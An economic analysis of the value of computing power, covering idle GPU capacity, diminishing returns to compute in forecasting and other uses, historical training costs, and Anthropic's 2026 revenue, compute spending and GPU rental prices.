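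At 5 per cent use, a GPU that rents for $2 an hour costs $40 per hour of full work. Companies accept this partly because new chips can take a long time to arrive, so giving one up is risky. Unlike office PCs, which sit idle because computing power is abundant, some GPUs sit idle because companies fear a shortage. TechRadar points out that this hoarding makes chips scarcer and raises prices further, which gives companies another reason to hoard.

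Discounts show what AI computing is worth outside busy hours. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic began selling answers at half price to customers who would wait up to 24 hours, which lets a company run the work whenever it has chips free. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek cut prices by 50 to 75 per cent, depending on the model, for eight hours a day when demand was low. It ended the offer that September. Customers who could wait therefore paid between a quarter and half of the usual price, whereas the price of spare time on a home computer fell to nearly nothing. Some buyers did have AI work that could wait, but the offers don't show how much.

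### Whether idle capacity belongs in the denominator

Value per operation is a fraction, and its denominator can be the operations people performed or the operations their machines could have performed. If all the machines together run at a fraction u of their capacity, then

value per unit of capacity = u × value per operation performed

Using Hilbert and López's estimate of 6 to 9 per cent, the choice changes the answer by a factor of 11 to 17. If processors were working for only a tenth of the hours people spent at them, the factor is over 100.

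Whether value is measured per unit of capacity or per operation performed matters much less for the trend, provided that the share of capacity in use stays roughly steady. Servers made up 17 per cent of general-purpose capacity in 1986 and 89 per cent of use. If they ran a third of the time, as in 2007, total use in 1986 would have been about 6 per cent of capacity, compared with 9 per cent in 2007. On that assumption, value per operation performed fell about one and a half times as much as value per unit of capacity, while capacity grew 21,000-fold.

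The correction is larger over the longer history. Nordhaus assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, but a PC in use 7 per cent of the time runs for only about 620. Correcting for this makes each operation in 2006 about three times as expensive, or about thirty times if the processor was busy for only a tenth of those hours. The seven-trillionfold fall in price since hand calculation would shrink to about two trillionfold in the first case and 200 billionfold in the second. The price of hand calculation needs no such correction, because it already covers only the work done.

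Operations performed are the right basis for measuring marginal value, because unused capacity performs none. Idle hours still have some value as insurance, since people pay for a machine that responds at once. But installed capacity is the better basis for forecasting what an investment in computing will earn, because the investor pays for every chip whether or not it is busy. The GPU in the earlier example rents for $2 an hour and earns $5 in an hour of full work, so it breaks even at 40 per cent use. At 80 per cent it earns $4 for every hour of rent, and at 20 per cent it earns $1 and loses money.

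Revenue per chip can fall even when customers pay as much as before for each answer, because more capacity can stand idle. Under Smith and colleagues' assumptions, a company that divides its chips equally between training and inference uses 50 per cent of its capacity. If it shifts to using four fifths of its chips for inference, it uses only 32 per cent, unless it can fill the hours of low demand with work that can wait.

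## What more computation buys within a single use

Weather forecasters, oil companies and chess programmers have run the same job on ever larger machines for decades. Their records show how much each increase in computing added when the use stayed the same. This matters because most of the fall in spending per instruction since 1986 happened within each type of machine, as owners ran far more instructions for similar purposes.

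### Five uses

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records for five uses of computing. These were chess, Go, weather prediction, oil exploration, and protein folding, which means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of chemical units. For each use, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power, so that every tenfold increase covers the same distance, and fitted a straight line.

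| Use | Performance | Computing power | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Positions examined per second | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | Operations per second | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error of temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Speed of the US government's forecasting computers | Error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 73–94% |
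| Protein folding | Match to the real shape, from 0 to 100 | Operations used | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | Speed of BP's computers | 43 percentage points | 85% |

In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results, and a player rated 242 points higher should score about 80 per cent of the available points.

The last two rows are based on little data. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding and found computing figures for only five models. They had planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP, partly because Chevron's recorded success rate jumped between 0 and 100 per cent from year to year. They also estimate that, with computing power held fixed, the drilling success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew so steadily that a regression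 can hardly separate its effect from that of time.

In all five uses, each equal step of improvement required multiplying the computing by the same factor. In chess, this is because each further move a program looks ahead multiplies the positions it must consider. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means considering a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the width, length and height of every box takes about eight times the computing. Forecasters also rerun the model from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the work by 50 to 100.

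### Three-day temperature forecasts

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) makes the government's forecasts. The average error of its three-day forecasts of daily high and low temperatures fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted is

error = 5.00 − 0.33·log₁₀(C)

where C is computing speed in billions of operations per second. NOAA's computing grew by about 51 per cent a year, or roughly 125-million-fold over those 45 years. That is 8.1 tenfold steps, which at 0.33 degrees each should have reduced the error by 2.7 degrees. It actually fell by 2.8.

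| Speed (billion operations per second) | Error (°F) | Improvement from one more billion per second (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 0.00000014 |

An extra unit of computing improves the forecast by about 0.143/C degrees, so a thousand times more computing makes the next unit a thousand times less useful. Suppose each degree of accuracy is worth v dollars a year and a unit of computing costs p dollars a year. The forecaster should buy until 0.143·v/C = p, which gives

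p·C = 0.143·v

Spending is then the same at any price, so the elasticity of demand ε is exactly 1. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the forecaster buys a hundred times as much, and the last operation is worth a hundredth of what it was. Rough estimates of ε for the whole economy are also close to 1. In practice, Thompson and colleagues found long periods in every use when spending rose by orders of magnitude, so better performance must have become worth more to these organisations, or their budgets had been too small to begin with.

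The straight line can't continue forever, because it predicts perfect forecasts after nine more tenfold increases in computing, and small errors in measuring today's weather grow quickly and would spoil any forecast. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 8 per cent. It matches the past almost as well, and predicts an error of 1.4 degrees after nine more tenfold increases. Across the five uses, 1 per cent more computing improved performance by 0.02 to 0.11 per cent. Thompson and colleagues compare this with estimates that 1 per cent more physical capital, such as buildings and machinery, raises national output by 0.25 to 0.4 per cent.

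### How much of the improvement came from computing

The percentages of variation explained are weak evidence of cause, because any two things that rise steadily over time will be correlated, and software improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program would have played at world-champion level on a 1994 personal computer. IBM's Deep Blue used vastly more computing when it beat Garry Kasparov several years later.

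Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in performance with changes in computing, which removes the shared trend. In chess, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing drops from 242 Elo points to 93, and computing explains only 3 per cent of the variation. The estimate for Go holds up much better, at 209 points. The effect on three-day weather forecasts falls to 0.21 degrees, and for longer forecasts it is too small to distinguish from chance. Thompson and colleagues argue that this test assumes benefits appear at once, although designers need time to exploit a new machine. They rely more on engineers' experiments. NOAA, for instance, tests whether a faster computer would help by letting a calculation that normally gets one hour run for two.

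The paper's appendix reports a protein-folding experiment in which the gain from computing was much smaller than the headline figure. The Rosetta@home project, which uses volunteers' computers, ran the same program with increasing amounts of computing. Each tenfold increase raised the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, depending on the difficulty of the protein. (The paper's text gives 3 to 8 per cent, but its table shows a tenth of that.) For the hardest proteins the gain was 0.3 points, compared with 6.7 across the five models, so most of the 6.7 probably came from better methods, above all AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind. But AlphaFold could not have worked without a great deal of computing, so the effects of better methods and more computing can't be fully separated.

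### What a small gain is worth

How fast returns diminish depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Elo is logarithmic because every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A gain of 242 points from ten times the computing therefore multiplies the odds by about four, so the returns look much better measured in odds than in points.

The value of a gain also depends on what people can do with it. The computers that played top-level chess cost the most in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue faced Kasparov, and then became cheaper even as the programs kept improving. By 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached, and few people would pay for a stronger one. The amount of computation useful for record-keeping is more firmly limited. Charles Rosenbauer, the founder of a computing company, estimates in an essay, *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological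 Stagnation* (2026), that a modern laptop could process records for the entire world's population in under an hour, even if each person's records took millions of computations.

Weather forecasts are different, because a small gain in accuracy affects many decisions. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, matched American deaths from 2005 to 2017 with the previous day's temperature forecasts. More people died when the weather was more extreme than forecast, and deaths did not fall when it was milder. They estimate that halving forecast errors would save 2,200 lives and be worth $2.1 billion a year, after subtracting the costs of acting on forecasts.

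By this estimate, the next tenfold increase in computing would cut the three-day error from 3.0 to about 2.7 degrees, or by 11 per cent. If day-ahead forecasts improved by the same proportion, and the benefit scaled with the improvement, the gain would be worth about half a billion dollars a year, or about $300 million using the lower estimate of 0.21 degrees. The whole US National Weather Service costs around $1 billion a year. The tenfold increase after that would be worth nearly as much but would take ten times as many extra operations, so each extra operation would be worth about a tenth as much.

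*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) found even larger sums at stake in hurricane forecasting. When forecasts underestimated the wind by 8 to 10 metres per second, damage in a typical county was over $220 million higher than with an accurate forecast. In 2007 the US government started a programme to improve hurricane forecasts, and the yearly reduction in wind-speed errors rose from 0.4 to 3 per cent. Molina and Rudik estimate that this faster progress cut the cost of a hurricane by 19 per cent, or about $2 billion per storm. The programme spent about $250 million between 2009 and 2019. Part of that paid for supercomputers, but the $2 billion also reflects better observations and better ways of feeding them into the models. They also show that each further reduction in error is worth less as the remaining error shrinks.

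### Inputs that did not get cheaper

Returns also diminish because computing is only one input. NOAA's staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015, while its computing grew more than a thousandfold. When computing grows that much and the number of people using it does not, each added unit contributes less.

In a realistic video game, a graphics chip can draw only what someone has designed, including the shape, surface and movement of every object. Rosenbauer argues that home machines can now run ray tracing, which calculates realistic lighting by following the paths of light rays, and that the remaining obstacle to realism is the cost of "small armies of artists". Many small studios choose simple, stylised graphics, which take less work to draw and less computation to render.

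Court documents from 2023 show that Sony's *The Last of Us Part II* cost about $220 million and employed around 200 people at its peak. Suppose artists spend 1,000 hours on one scene at $50 an hour, for a total of $50,000. A console ten times faster could show ten times as much detail, but if the artists' work grew in proportion, the scene would cost $500,000. A studio that can't sell many more copies or charge much more will leave some of the new power unused. In practice the work grows more slowly than the detail, because artists reuse objects, scan real ones and let software generate landscapes.

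Cheap computing also lets programmers, who are expensive, save their own time. Rosenbauer complains that software grows less efficient faster than hardware improves, and that web browsers use huge resources to show text and pictures. Much of this waste makes economic sense. A week of a programmer's time might cost $3,000 in 2006 dollars. At the median price of computing in the 1950s, spending that week on making a program more efficient paid off if it saved about four billion computations over the program's life. At 2000–2006 prices, it had to save about 20 billion billion. When the savings would be smaller, it was cheaper to let the program run slowly, so many operations in ordinary software do work that a better program would avoid.

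Data is a third such input, and with enough of it a new method can need far less computing. NOAA (2025) reports that its AI weather model needs about 0.3 per cent of the computing that its main physics model uses for a 16-day forecast, a saving of two and a half tenfold steps on the earlier scale. The AI model is generally more accurate, though somewhat worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, it entered service in December 2025 and builds on Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which NOAA trained further on archives of past weather. CBS News points out that the 0.3 per cent figure excludes the computing needed for training. Making the archives also took computing, because physics models had to turn decades of observations into a consistent record.

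### Uses that need a minimum amount of computing

In other uses, computing is worth almost nothing until there is enough of it. ENIAC produced weather forecasts in 1950 too slowly for them to be useful, but a machine several times faster made such forecasts useful. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow for the most complex models of how seismic waves travel through rock, so oil companies surveyed the ground in flat slices. Three-dimensional surveys became possible by 1982. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of about 70 per cent for wells drilled with these surveys and 30 to 35 per cent for wells drilled without them.

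Training a large AI model is a more extreme case. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, based on a talk by Neil Thompson, assumes that training a leading model takes about 10²⁶ floating-point operations and estimates the cost on hardware from 1946, 2012 and 2026. In 1946, the job would have needed about 700 trillion ENIACs running constantly for nine years, with electricity included in the cost. In 2012, it would have needed 67 copies of Titan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, running for seven years at a quarter of peak speed. In 2026, it would need 70 million hours on H100s rented at $1.50 an hour.

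The table adds the decades in between, starting from the 1946 figure and applying the rates of price decline that Nordhaus found. The last column assumes that the world now produces $120 trillion a year.

| Hardware prices of | Cost of 10²⁶ operations (2026 dollars) | Equivalent in present world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 billion trillion | 70 million years |
| 1965 | about 2 million trillion | 15,000 years |
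| 1975 | about 50,000 trillion | 400 years |
| 1985 | about 5,000 trillion | 45 years |
| 1995 | about 2.5 trillion | a week |
| 2012 | 12 billion | 53 minutes |
| 2026 | 105 million | 28 seconds |

The figures for 1965 to 1995 are probably too low, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, because the same method gives about $2.4 billion for 2006, which is less than the Titan figure for 2012. MIT FutureTech reports a 719 trillion-fold fall from 1946 to 2012, but the fall calculated from its own totals is about 720 billion-fold.

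MIT FutureTech concludes that inefficient hardware held AI back for 70 years. Many of the ideas already existed by the 1950s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described predicting the next word from the words before it in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957. The argument is strong for the decades before 2000 but weaker for 2012. OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 language model that first handled a wide range of tasks from a few examples, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Those would have cost roughly $38 million at the 2012 price, which Google could easily have paid, but researchers did not invent the transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, until 2017. MIT FutureTech argues that cheaper hardware would have led to such ideas sooner, and that the training text also depended on cheap computers, since millions of people had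 to be online to write it.

A single number also makes the minimum look more exact than it is. Smaller language models have some value, and better methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires.

On the demand curve, a use that is worth V dollars and needs at least M operations attracts a buyer only when

p < V/M

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and would then earn its owner $5 billion beyond the cost of running it. Training breaks even at a price of $50 per billion billion operations. At the 2012 price of $120, the owner would have lost $7 billion. At today's price of about $1.05, the model is worth nearly 50 times what it costs to train.

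In 1985, more computing could do little more for payroll and record-keeping, and each improvement in weather forecasting needed ten times the computing. A forecaster who considered only the known uses of computers would have expected spending to stay flat or fall as prices dropped. That forecast would have missed language models, because training one at 1985 prices would have cost many times the world's yearly output and nobody could observe what it was worth.

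The same forecaster could still have been right about the value of an operation. A use that becomes affordable only after the price falls must be worth less per operation than the old price, or someone would already have paid for it. Uses that need a large minimum amount of computation can therefore make the computing industry much larger without making an operation more valuable. The exceptions are uses nobody had thought of at the old price and uses that become more valuable after they arrive.

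Rosenbauer doubts that waiting for more computing often reveals hidden value. He argues that people adopt a truly useful technology while it is still primitive, and that virtual reality's failure to spread suggests it has little to offer. But he also writes that a lack of computing held back machine learning in the 1980s, so by his own account at least one very useful technology looked unpromising for decades.

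## What AI compute has earned so far

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, disclosed its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic earned 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen several-fold a year in recent years. Earnings per chip can rise while prices fall because price is only one of three things that determine those earnings.

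### Price, output and the share sold

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are on average a little shorter than a word. Many business customers pay by the token, and others pay a monthly fee that works out at some price per token. It follows that

revenue per unit of compute = price per token × tokens per unit of compute × share of compute whose output the company sells

Compute can be measured in chip-hours, operations or dollars of spending, as long as the unit is the same throughout. The last factor is needed because AI companies also use their chips to train new models, run experiments and answer people who pay nothing.

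Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens, produces a million tokens per chip-hour, and sells the output of half its chips. Averaged over all its chips, it earns $5 per chip-hour. A year later it charges $2, better software lets each chip produce ten million tokens an hour, and it sells the output of 60 per cent of its chips. It now earns $12 per chip-hour, although its price has fallen by 80 per cent. If output per chip had risen only fivefold and the share sold had stayed at half, it would still earn $5.

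22V Research (2026), which advises investors, names the average token price and the share of compute that earns money as key to Anthropic's profit margin. It expects the price to fall and the share to rise.

The identity is true by definition, so it cannot explain why revenue changes, and its factors often move together. A smaller model produces more tokens per chip-hour, but because it is cheaper to run, its price per token is also lower. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. The price of a completed task is therefore often more informative than the price of a token, and the identity works equally well with tasks in place of tokens.

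### The price of a given ability

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen. It calculates the cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price at which any provider sold those tokens, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

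The rate of decline varied widely around the average. The cost of the highest scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. The estimated fall was smaller by almost a factor of two when Gundlach and colleagues included every model, not only the best value. They had only 21 prices for software engineering, too few to rule out that the cost had not fallen.

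To estimate how much of the price drop came from better methods, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After accounting for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold drop each year to methods that need fewer operations for the same result.

These estimates imply that revenue per operation falls quickly if the product doesn't change. If the price of an answer falls to between a fifth and a tenth of its level a year earlier, and the answer takes a third as many operations, each operation earns 40 to 70 per cent less. If an AI company never improved its models, the value of its compute would fall much as the value of ordinary computing has since the 1940s.

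Customers, however, mostly move on to better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark on the models of the day stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and generated longer reasoning. Buyers who always chose recent models got better results but paid about the same or more per job.

Price cuts in 2026 followed the same pattern. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, its Opus 5.5 model cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cost about 25 per cent less on typical work than Fable 5. Anthropic said it kept its margins, so its own cost per task must have fallen by about as much. Revenue per chip serving those tasks would then hardly change, and total revenue from Opus would grow only if customers ran more than 1.67 times as many tasks as before.

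### Anthropic's revenue and its compute

The best-known figures on AI revenue and compute come from a mid-2026 blog post by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. He estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and AI companies' compute threefold. Dividing one by the other implies that revenue per unit of compute rose about 3.3-fold a year. Patel uses this to argue that chips may come to earn a worker's wage, but the growth figures describe past growth and can now be checked against Anthropic's accounts.

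Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* supports the revenue figure. It reports revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, twelve times that of 2024, and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times that of the same months in 2025. Patel also expected Anthropic to end 2026 with revenue of $100 billion to $150 billion, which is plausible only as an annual rate. If revenue grows as fast in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, it will be about $25 billion for the quarter, an annual rate of nearly $100 billion, and about $58 billion for the calendar year.

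Patel's compute figure is harder to check because the accounts show how much Anthropic spent on compute but not how much compute it got. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 14.7 times that of a year earlier, while spending on compute and infrastructure was four times as high. Revenue per dollar of that spending therefore rose about 3.7-fold.

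The table covers the quarters that can be worked out from published figures. The two middle rows come from subtracting one quarter's figures from the half-year totals.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Second, 2025 | 0.78 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| First, 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |

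The amount of computing a dollar bought changed from quarter to quarter. If the chips Anthropic rents improved at the 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI found for chip purchases, four times the money bought six times the operations, and revenue per operation rose about 2.5-fold. If a shortage instead raised Anthropic's average cost of computing by a fifth, revenue per operation rose about 4.4-fold. Patel's figure of 3.3 lies between the two.

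Anthropic's accounts may not represent the industry, and the evidence on its main rival, OpenAI, is weaker. OpenAI has not published accounts, but its audited figures for 2025 leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, citing reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron that the Financial Times verified. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. If those payments were all for compute, and OpenAI bought none elsewhere, it earned roughly 80 cents in revenue per dollar spent on compute. Neither assumption is quite right, so the figure shows only that OpenAI's revenue per dollar of compute in 2025 was probably closer to Anthropic's in 2025 than to Anthropic's in 2026.

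Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute also depends on timing. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand jumped in 2026, its compute spending could not rise as quickly. The ratio can also fall if new capacity arrives before the customers do, and Anthropic warns investors about this. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with a stated price will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once all the capacity is delivered. Third-quarter revenue ran at about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that rate, Anthropic would earn at most 66 cents per dollar of compute, about a third of the second-quarter figure.

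### What AI chips rent for

Rental prices are a second measure of what AI compute is worth to buyers. Patel wrote that spot prices, the prices of chips rented at short notice, were more than 40 per cent above their February 2026 low. Several indices also show that rents rose, though by different amounts.

Rents had fallen for a long time before they rose. Crosley (2025) reports in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* that the price of renting an H100 fell on one index from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, as hundreds of providers entered the market. A report on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), says that early in 2026 rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell further, to about 23 per cent below their January level. Then demand surged, and the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April on an index by the firm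 Ornn, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).

By late October, the H100's rent had risen 35 per cent since January and the B200's 120 per cent, according to Ornn data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Since the dip, the H100's rent had risen about 75 per cent and the B200's had nearly tripled, so Patel's 40 per cent is believable for the middle of the year.

Other measures show a smaller change. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a gap of 79 cents between an index of actual rentals and advertised prices in the same weeks of October. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks the posted prices of 75 providers over a longer period.

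| Chip | Measure | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 (September 2024) | $2.36 (June 2025) |
| H100 | Actual rentals | – | $2.74 (October 2026) |
| H100 | Advertised median | – | $3.53 (October 2026) |
| B200 | Ornn index | $2.31 (March 2026) | $4.95 (April 2026) |
| Chips launched in 2024 or later | Posted median | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) |
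| Chips launched in 2020–2023 | Posted median | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |
| Older chips | Posted median | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) |

The rent of an H100 hardly changed over two years. The large rise was in rents for the newest chips, partly because better chips entered that group. Even a steady rent is unusual, because computers normally lose value as better ones appear. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed the Ornn data and found rents 9 to 143 per cent higher than if each chip had lost its value evenly over six years.

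The largest AI companies pay more than the prices in these indices. Patel wrote, without naming a source, that Google was "reportedly" paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. At about 730 hours a month, that is about $11.20 per GPU-hour, which Patel noted is roughly twice the spot price.

A similar contract is better documented. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that SpaceX disclosed in its share prospectus that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or at most $7.80 per GPU-hour. Many of the chips there are older than the ones Google is said to rent, which would explain a lower price. Both contracts cost far more per GPU-hour than renting an H100 on the open market. Patel attributes the difference to AI companies' need for security for their models and customers' data, and for enough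 chips in one place to use them efficiently, neither of which spot rental can provide.

### Better models, scarce chips, margins and the share sold

Patel listed three ways a company's revenue can grow faster than its compute: its margin can rise, compute can become more expensive, or the company can use a larger share of its compute to serve customers. He thought all three were happening. For the third, he cited Epoch AI's estimate that inference made up about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and he thought the share had since risen to nearly 50 per cent, if not higher.

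At Anthropic, the share moved the other way. Tom's Hardware compared the company's spending on serving paying customers with its total compute spending. Dividing revenue by each figure separates the rise in earnings into its parts.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per dollar spent serving customers | $1.14 | $6.84 | 6.0-fold |
| Share of compute spent serving customers, at most | 44% | 27% | 0.61-fold |
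| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.50 | $1.82 | 3.7-fold |

Anthropic more than tripled its revenue per dollar of compute while using a smaller share of that compute to serve customers. In early 2026, at least 66 per cent of its compute went to training, research and its own staff's use of Claude. If the share serving customers had stayed at 44 per cent, with the same revenue per dollar of serving, the company would have earned about $3 per dollar of compute. It could not have reached that figure simply by keeping the share at 44 per cent, because much of the demand in 2026 came from the better models that its research had produced.

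The sixfold rise reflects changes in both the price of a token and the number of tokens that a dollar of compute can produce. If Anthropic had used the whole threefold yearly gain from better methods to make serving cheaper, that gain would explain half of the rise on a logarithmic scale, or a little more, and a twofold rise in the average price of a token would explain the rest. A company can also use the gain to make its models more capable, so that they cost as much to run but sell for more. The average price of a token can also rise even when every model gets cheaper, because customers switch from small models to large ones.

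Anthropic's margin reflects the same rise. After serving costs, the company kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later, the latter in line with Patel's estimate of over 80 per cent. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that almost half of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that sales, marketing and partners took 19 per cent of revenue, up from 10. After both serving costs and these costs, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar.

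Scarce chips and better models both raise the price that customers pay, but they benefit different people. If models improve while chips are plentiful, competition among chip owners keeps rents close to cost, and the extra money goes to whichever company has the best model. A chip shortage benefits all chip owners, including those who run freely available models on old chips. The A100, a chip from 2020, rented for more in October 2026 than in January, which is strong evidence of scarcity.

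Patel estimates that AI compute can grow threefold a year, with a 1.4-fold gain from better chips, 1.2-fold from new factories, and 1.8-fold from production capacity that AI takes from phones and other devices. He says supply is slow to respond because none of these can speed up much within a year or two. Anthropic reports that customers have consistently wanted more than its compute could deliver, and when it buys extra capacity at short notice it usually pays more per unit.

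Better models were surely part of the cause too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that one-year H100 rents had risen 40 per cent by spring, and attributes the rise to demand for Claude's new programming model, the popularity of open-weight models, and AI companies spending newly raised money on chips. A company that uses raised money to rent chips and train a model it hopes to sell later pushes up the price of compute whether or not anyone buys the model. Rents therefore measure what buyers expect compute to earn, and those expectations can be wrong.

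### How buyers respond to cheaper tokens

Studies of ordinary cloud machines have put the price elasticity of demand ε below or only slightly above 1. For AI tokens, the evidence is mostly theoretical. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model companies that build AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a job in many steps. When tokens get cheaper, these companies redesign their agents to use more of them, with longer reasoning, more memory and more checking of results. If the price halves and a company adds enough checking to triple the tokens used per job, its spending per job rises by half.

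Zhang and Zhang show that under general conditions such redesign makes demand for compute very elastic, so that lower prices raise total spending. They confirm this with a simulation, but it contains only the mechanisms they assumed, so it cannot show that real companies behave this way. The redesign itself is easy to observe, but it may have a limit, since at some point further checking stops improving the answer.

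A naive estimate from Anthropic's figures gives an elasticity ε of 2.1 to 2.6. If the price of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold in a year and revenue rises 14-fold, the quantity sold, measured in units of constant ability, rises 70- to 140-fold, and the estimate attributes all of that rise to the lower price. It is almost certainly too high, for the same reason that simple estimates for computers were. Nearly 12,000 organisations spent at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic in 2026, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, and many of them came for abilities that no model had offered before at any price. Some also switched from rival AI companies, which adds to Anthropic's sales but not to the industry's.

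If ε were exactly 1, the whole 14-fold rise would have to come from new abilities and new customers. The accounts are as consistent with that as with an ε of 2.

The rental market gives clearer evidence that demand has shifted. Between January and October 2026 the rent of an H100 rose by 35 per cent, while the world's stock of AI compute must have increased about 2.6-fold if it kept growing at its recent rate. If the demand curve had stayed fixed, buyers would have taken more compute only at a lower price, so the curve must have moved. For any ε between 0.5 and 2, buyers at a constant price would have wanted three to five times as much compute in October as in January. The calculation gives almost no information about ε, because demand moved so much more than price did.

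### A few years compared with forty

From 1959 to 2000, spending on computers grew faster than the American economy, while revenue per operation fell almost as steeply as the price. After 2000, spending no longer outgrew the economy. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue per unit of compute rose. The early computer industry had no rise on that scale, though there have been short reversals since, such as the rise after 2015 in the price of one kind of processor performance.

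The AI record is too short to estimate ε, the price elasticity of demand. If the hardware price of an operation falls by about a third each year, as Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips implies, it falls 3.3-fold over three years. With an ε of 1.2, roughly the value for American computing before 2000, spending would then rise by 27 per cent. With 0.9, the value after 2000, it would fall by 11 per cent. These outcomes differ by a factor of 1.4, and Anthropic's revenue has been growing by more than that in a single quarter for other reasons. The computer record is long enough to distinguish the two values, because the price fell 200-million-fold between 1959 and 2000 and the same difference in ε would have changed spending about 300-fold.

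A few years are also too short to show when buyers will have enough. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by about 46 per cent in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calls the reason for this slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances, since it could mean that demand for its programming tools is nearing saturation.

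Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers other explanations, including dissatisfaction with several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI, and a possible seasonal dip, and expects growth to pick up again. Hindustan Times adds that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been steering their staff towards their own tools, and that companies have begun to cap what their engineers spend on AI after a craze for using as many tokens as possible. Spending caps would lower the industry's revenue per unit of compute, but losing customers to other providers would not if those customers spent the same money elsewhere. One company's revenue can't distinguish the two cases. Rents were still rising in October, which suggests that at least until then somebody else wanted the chips.

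## How far the history carries over to AI compute

AI revenue data cover too few years to show how fast a unit of compute loses value as the stock grows, so forecasters rely on longer histories, though they disagree about which one to use. A unit will lose most of its value as companies install more if AI compute behaves like earlier computing, but it could keep much of its value if AI compute behaves like a growing workforce.

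### Saturated products and human calculators

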